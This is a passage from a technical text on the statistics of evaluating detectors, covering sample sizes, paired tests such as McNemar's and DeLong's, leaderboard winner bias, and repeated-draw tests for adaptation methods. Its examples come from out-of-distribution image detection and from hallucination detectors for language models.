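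The audit's trivia labels may be faulty too. The audit marked 6% of the language model's answers correct, but Li and colleagues' narrow intervals on TriviaQA imply a far more even split between right and wrong answers for the same model. Exact matching may have rejected many correct answers, though the two studies also used different prompts and precision.

A few wrong labels can decide whether a test supports a claim of a very low false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim had two people check 200 of their difficult benign prompts. The two disagreed on one, which Shire and Kim treat as a label-error rate of 0.5% (Wilson interval 0.1% to 2.8%), but two checkers can agree on a wrong label. The first checker judged three of the 200 not clearly benign, which gives a rate of 1.5% (interval 0.5% to 4.3%). Either rate is too small to explain a false-alarm rate of 31%. But if 1% of the negatives in a test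 were really attacks, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and no number of such negatives could show a rate below 0.1%. The operator has to check the label of every apparent false alarm, and also some of the unflagged negatives, so that the corrections don't all favour the detector.

### Sample sizes for common claims

These sizes assume independent, correctly labelled examples and a threshold chosen beforehand on other data. If the examples are clustered, the sizes for averages grow by a factor equal to the design effect. The first six rows and the last two use one-sided 95% limits. The AUROC rows with a margin of error use the Hanley–McNeil formula.

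| Claim | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate below 5% | 59 negatives with no false alarm, or 93 with one |
| False-alarm rate below 1% | 299 negatives with no false alarm, or 473 with one |
| False-alarm rate below 0.1% | About 3,000 negatives with no false alarm, or 4,740 with one |
| Detection rate above 90% | 29 positives with no miss, or 46 with one |
| Detection rate above 99% | 299 positives with no miss, or 473 with one |
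| At least half of alarms genuine, when 1 input in 1,000 is positive and the detector misses almost none | About 3,000 negatives with no false alarm |
| A rate near 50%, to within 10 points | 97 |
| A rate near 50%, to within 5 points | 385 |
| A threshold for 1% false alarms, with a standard error of a fifth of that rate | About 2,500 negatives |
| An AUROC near 0.85, to within 0.10 | 30 in each class, or 23 positives and a very large number of negatives |
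| An AUROC near 0.85, to within 0.05 | 117 in each class, or 90 positives and a very large number of negatives |
| An AUROC near 0.85, to within 0.02 | About 720 in each class |
| AUROC above 0.95, after perfect separation | 59 in the smaller class |
| AUROC above 0.99, after perfect separation | 299 in the smaller class |

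## Comparing detectors and adaptation methods on a small test set

An operator choosing between two detectors needs to know how uncertain the difference between their scores is. If both detectors were tested on the same pictures, the difference can be much less uncertain than either score, because pictures that are hard for one detector are usually hard for the other. A test set with unusually many hard pictures then lowers both scores and leaves the difference almost unchanged.

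### Paired standard errors

If two estimates have standard errors SE_A and SE_B and a correlation ρ, the standard error of their difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B).

Miller gives this formula for average scores, and it also holds for AUROCs. If two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.03 and their correlation is 0.8, their difference has a standard error of 0.019. If the estimates were independent, it would be 0.042, and reducing it to 0.019 would take five times as many examples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because the extra precision needs no new data.

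Suppose the two AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.85, with separate 95% intervals of 0.74 to 0.86 and 0.79 to 0.91. The paired interval for the difference, 0.013 to 0.087, excludes zero even though the separate intervals overlap. People often misread such overlap as meaning that the detectors can't be told apart.

Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and gives a variance reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half. If several examples come from one source, the differences within that source can also be correlated, so the standard error of the difference needs the same correction for clusters as the standard error of a single score.

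### McNemar's test for decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, McNemar's test uses only the examples on which exactly one of the two detectors is right. If the detectors are equally good, each such example is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose detector A flags 92 of 100 OOD pictures and detector B flags 85. If A alone flags eight pictures and B alone flags one, the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 in nine fair coin tosses, which is 0.039. If A alone flags 15 and B alone flags eight, the totals are still 92 and 85, but the p-value is 0.21. Readers therefore can't carry out the test if a paper reports only the two detection rates.

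Five disagreements between two detectors can't give a significant result at the 5% level, since even a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. It takes at least six, and if there are exactly six, they must all favour the same detector. On 30 pictures, two good detectors may well disagree on fewer than six.

The operator should run the test separately on positives and negatives. Otherwise, if the test set contains mostly positives, a detector can appear better just because its threshold makes it flag more inputs of both kinds.

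### Paired tests for AUROC

DeLong's method can also compare two detectors. For each example, it subtracts the share of correctly ordered pairs under one detector from the share under the other. It then uses these differences in place of the shares in the calculation for one detector.

Suppose a second detector ranks the ten roadside pictures in the table the same way, except that it puts the lorry in fog above the cart. Its AUROC is 0.917, compared with 0.875 for the first detector. The lorry's share rises by 0.25, the cart's rises by 0.17, and the other shares don't change. The paired standard error of the difference in AUROC is 0.059, whereas treating the two AUROCs as independent would give 0.151. The difference of 0.042 is still smaller than its paired standard error, as it should be when it depends on a single pair of pictures.

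A paired bootstrap calculates both detectors' AUROCs on each resample and builds the interval from their differences. Resampling separately for each detector would lose the benefit of pairing. Both methods keep the weaknesses they have with one detector, so if both detectors separate the classes perfectly, the methods give a difference of zero with no uncertainty.

### A large gap and a tiny one

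In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a program that reads a question and a language model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Its AUROC on 1,953 held-out answers was 0.863. The best other method tested on all of these answers, which combined the model's stated confidence with the length of the answer, scored 0.649. DeLong's test for the difference gave p < 0.001.

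The gap of 0.214 is so large that pairing hardly matters. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.008 and 0.013, so the gap is 14 standard errors even if the two AUROCs are treated as independent. The test ignores that three models answered many of the same questions, but counting three answers as one would raise the standard error by a factor of at most about √3, which still leaves a gap of eight standard errors. Hayes and colleagues also left out two competing detectors that had been run only on the text questions. Comparing them with Pinocchio's result on the full set would have mixed differences between detectors with differences between questions.

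Some of Hayes and colleagues' smaller comparisons can't support a conclusion. They tested Pinocchio on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks. Over all 700 answers, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.237 higher than the best rival's. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, another method, SPUQ, scored 0.827 and Pinocchio scored 0.791. They take this and a few similar results as a sign that methods based on repeated sampling work when answers are short. But Llama got only two of the SimpleQA questions right, so each AUROC is the average of two numbers, one for each correct answer. Its standard error is 0.12 or 0.19 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, depending on which class counts as positive.

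### Rankings on 655 images

Fi-ImageNet-1k, the benchmark that Rozumnyi and colleagues published in September 2026, falls between these extremes. Its OOD images come from the ImageNet validation set. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 of those images without a valid ImageNet class. Two annotators checked each one, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. These cover 522 kinds of object, so few images share a kind and clustering should have little effect.

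With 48,365 ID images, the threshold error is negligible, so the standard error of FPR95 on the 655 OOD images is at most 1.95 percentage points. On EVA02-L, one of eight classifiers in the main tests, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 65.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best result on the hardest of the other datasets. The 16.8-point gap is about nine standard errors, so this test set is more than large enough to show that the benchmark is harder.

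To find out whether they are also enough to rank detectors, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 655 images from each of 14 larger OOD datasets. They kept the ID images and the trained classifiers fixed. They measured agreement between the ranking of the 21 detectors on each draw and the ranking on the full dataset with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Here are four of the results for EVA02-L:

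| Dataset | Images | FPR95 of the best detector | Standard deviation over draws | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNat-OOD Plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.43 points | 0.970 |
| COOD | 10,350 | 13.8% | 1.30 points | 0.952 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 1.36 points | 0.980 |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 1.89 points | 0.985 |

Across all classifiers and datasets, the average correlation ranged from 0.95 to 1.00. With 21 detectors, a correlation of 0.95 still means that detectors typically shift by nearly two places in the ranking. The correlation is high partly because some detectors are far worse than the rest and stay at the bottom in every draw. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with EVA02-L, FPR95 ranges from 65.0% to 87.2%, but 13 of the 21 detectors are within 3.2 points of the best.

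Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore don't claim a definitive order among the top detectors. They put the largest gap between the best two at 2.6 points, although their table shows 2.8 points for the classifier DINOv3-7B (64.4% against 67.2%). They call this gap comparable to the sampling error, but a paired test might still detect it. A gap of 2.8 points is about 18 of the 655 images, which would be significant by McNemar's test if the two detectors disagreed on no more than about 84 images. The paper doesn't give the number of disagreements.

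The choice of measure matters at the top as well. FPR95 and AUROC pick different winners for at least five of the eight classifiers.

### A reversal on 30 queries

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared 13 hallucination detectors on seven benchmarks. The smallest, Long-Text QA, has 30 queries, each with five questions about a financial or regulatory document. Two ways of averaging the same results gave different winners:

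| Detector | Mean of five folds | All predictions pooled | 95% interval (pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Hybrid | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| CoCoA SP | 0.683 | 0.728 | 0.53 to 0.92 |

Five-fold cross-validation splits the 30 queries into five groups of six, and each group in turn serves as the test set for a detector trained on the other four. The first column averages the five AUROCs, and the second gives one AUROC calculated from all 30 predictions. The pooled values are consistent with 14 answers in one class and 16 in the other, which makes 224 pairs with one answer from each class. Only about 44 of those pairs fall within a single fold, so the fold average leaves out about four fifths of the comparisons.

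Gated Hybrid includes a classifier that learns from the training queries, so its scores may be on a slightly different scale in each fold. Pooling the folds penalises such differences, as would using a single threshold in practice. CoCoA SP involves no training, so its scores are the same in both calculations. Its AUROC still rose by 0.045 when pairs from different folds were included, which is as large as the gap between the two detectors. With standard errors of about 0.10 for each detector, neither ranking is good evidence that one is better.

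The leading family of methods was the same under both calculations on the other six benchmarks, which have 154 to 200 examples. Pawar and colleagues point out that the leader's interval overlaps at least one rival's on every benchmark. But they ran no paired tests between detectors, and there can be a real difference even when intervals overlap. On handwritten cheques, the best detector scored 0.749 (0.65 to 0.84) and CoCoA SP scored 0.617 (0.51 to 0.71). If the two estimates have a correlation of at least 0.1, that difference is significant at the 5% level, before correcting for the number of comparisons.

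When each detector was tested against chance on Long-Text QA, the p-value was 0.036 for CoCoA SP and 0.084 for Gated Hybrid. This doesn't show that CoCoA SP is better, since two nearly equal detectors can easily have p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

The next table compares each gap with its standard error. These errors are calculated as if the two scores in each comparison were independent, and a paired analysis would normally make them smaller.

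| Comparison | Examples in the smaller class | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio and its best full-set rival | About 900 | 0.214 | 0.015 |
| Best two detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k, with DINOv3-7B | 655 | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |
| CoCoA SP and Gated Hybrid on Long-Text QA, pooled | 14 | 0.040 | 0.14 |
| SPUQ and Pinocchio on SimpleQA | 2 | 0.036 | At least 0.17 |

### Detectors that have to be fitted again

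DeLong's test and the bootstrap compare two trained detectors, but they don't show which method would do better after retraining on new data. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept every detector fixed across their 1,000 draws, which is one reason the rankings were so stable.

Refitting can add a lot of variation. When Pawar and colleagues had the same language model answer the Long-Text QA queries again, the class sizes implied by the results changed from 14 and 16 to 6 and 24, and Gated Hybrid's pooled AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.521. The amount of variation also depends on the task. *PWLR* (2026) rebuilt a detector three times from newly generated reference material. The results hardly changed on a broad set of ImageNet classes but varied more on similar-looking bird species. Keeping the same support images for every rebuild greatly reduced the variation on the bird species, so the choice of those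 images was an important source of it.

Pairing helps here too, if every method gets the same training sample in each repeat. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) measured how much OOD verdicts change when the reference data change. The overall level of instability varied by a few percent between random seeds, but the scores being compared moved together, with correlations of at least 0.85.

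Repeating a comparison on more splits doesn't replace collecting more data, however. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) compared detectors over 100 train-test splits and used a Mann–Whitney test, which treats the 100 results as independent. But the results are correlated, because splits of one dataset share most of their examples. Running 1,000 splits of the same images could therefore make a trivial difference statistically significant.

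### Reporting the best of many

The detector that leads on a test set has probably had some luck, so its score tends to be too good. Suppose 21 detectors are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 21 such errors averages 1.89 standard deviations, so the winner looks 3.8 points better than it is, on average. With two detectors, the average bias would be 1.1 points.

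Testing all the detectors on the same examples reduces the bias from picking the top scorer. An error that affects every detector equally doesn't help any of them win, so the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the detectors' errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the top scorer of 21 detectors looks 1.7 points better than it is.

On Fi-ImageNet-1k, this bias makes the best FPR95 look too low. The bias is smaller on datasets with tens of thousands of images, so the true gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and those datasets is probably slightly larger than reported.

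*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the bias on public leaderboards for language models. In its snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 models and 500 programming tasks, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues' correction repeatedly draws 268 tasks with replacement from the 500 and finds the model with the highest score on each draw. It then subtracts that model's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. The estimated bias in the winner's score is the average difference, multiplied by √(268/500) because the full set is less noisy. Drawing 500 tasks each time would work less well, because chance gaps between equally good models would be as large as the noise in the draws and would look like real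 differences. Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing a winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, averaged over 14 benchmarks.

An operator with enough labelled pictures doesn't need such a correction if they choose the detector on one set and report its score on another. If 200 pictures are split in half, the reported score is unbiased, but its standard error is 1.4 times what it would be with all 200. The operator may still choose the wrong detector, but if the detectors are nearly equal, the chosen one will perform almost as well as the best.

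Splitting only 30 labelled pictures leaves too few either to choose a detector or to check it. It is better to choose one detector in advance, from published results on similar data, and use all 30 to check it. The operator should also fix the measure and the averaging method in advance, since trying several and reporting the most favourable inflates the result, just as trying several detectors does.

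Claims that one detector beats others need a correction for the number of comparisons. Twenty-one detectors make 210 pairs, so even if all were equally good, tests at the 5% level would find about ten differences. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/210, the next with 0.05/209 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. This limits the chance of any false claim to 5%, but it doesn't correct the winner's inflated score. When the test set is small, it is usually more honest to report a top group of detectors that the tests can't separate than to name a single winner. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports such a group and checks the result with Holm's method.

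### Repeated draws for adaptation methods

An adaptation method produces a new model each time it runs. The result depends on the random seed, the choice and order of adaptation inputs, and the evaluation set. A single run can't show how much each of these matters. Even the 100 fog runs by Hwang and colleagues leave out the variation from drawing different images, because they all used the same 50,000.

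For an operator who expects to adapt on 30 pictures, a fair test would go as follows:

1. Choose the methods and all their settings, including the number of training steps, without looking at the evaluation labels. Include the source model as one of the methods.
2. Set aside a labelled evaluation set. Its pictures should come from different vehicles and, if possible, different mornings than the adaptation pictures.
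3. Draw 30 pictures from a larger unlabelled pool, in the kind of order the camera would deliver. If real pictures would come from one stretch of traffic, draw a whole stretch.
4. Restart every method from the source model, and give each the same 30 pictures in the same order.
5. Freeze each adapted model, measure its accuracy on the evaluation set and subtract the source model's accuracy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new draws and new seeds.
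7. Report the mean gain, its spread over the draws, the worst result and the share of runs in which accuracy fell. Compare two methods by their difference within each draw.

Evaluating on pictures not used for adaptation matters because accuracy on the adaptation pictures can be too high, by eight points in one BoTTA result. The operator can separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the pictures by running a few of the draws several times with different seeds.

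The pool should be much larger than a single draw. Draws of 30 from a pool of 40 share most of their pictures, and their averages vary only half as much as those of independent sets. A pool of 300 can be split into ten sets of 30 that don't overlap.

A comparison should report the share of runs that got worse as well as the mean, because the mean can hide rare large losses. If nine runs gain 5 points and one loses 25, the mean gain is 2 points. An operator who will adapt only once may reasonably prefer a method that always gains 1 point. The share should also have an interval. If two runs out of ten got worse, the Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%. Showing that fewer than 5% of draws do harm takes 59 independent draws without a loss.

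More draws don't make up for a small evaluation set. Suppose the gain varies between draws with a standard deviation of 4 points, and exactly one of the adapted and source models is right on 20% of pictures. Ten draws contribute a standard error of 4/√10, or 1.3 points, to the mean gain. With 200 evaluation pictures, the choice of those pictures contributes up to √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points, however many draws there are. A method with a true gain of 2 points would have about a one in four chance of looking harmful. Since every run uses the same evaluation set, an unlucky set can make most of the runs look harmful.

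This test has to be run beforehand, on labelled pictures from earlier fogs or on clear-day pictures with artificial fog, because the operator who has only 30 foggy pictures can't run it on them. The result applies to the new fog only to the extent that the new fog resembles the fog in the test pictures.
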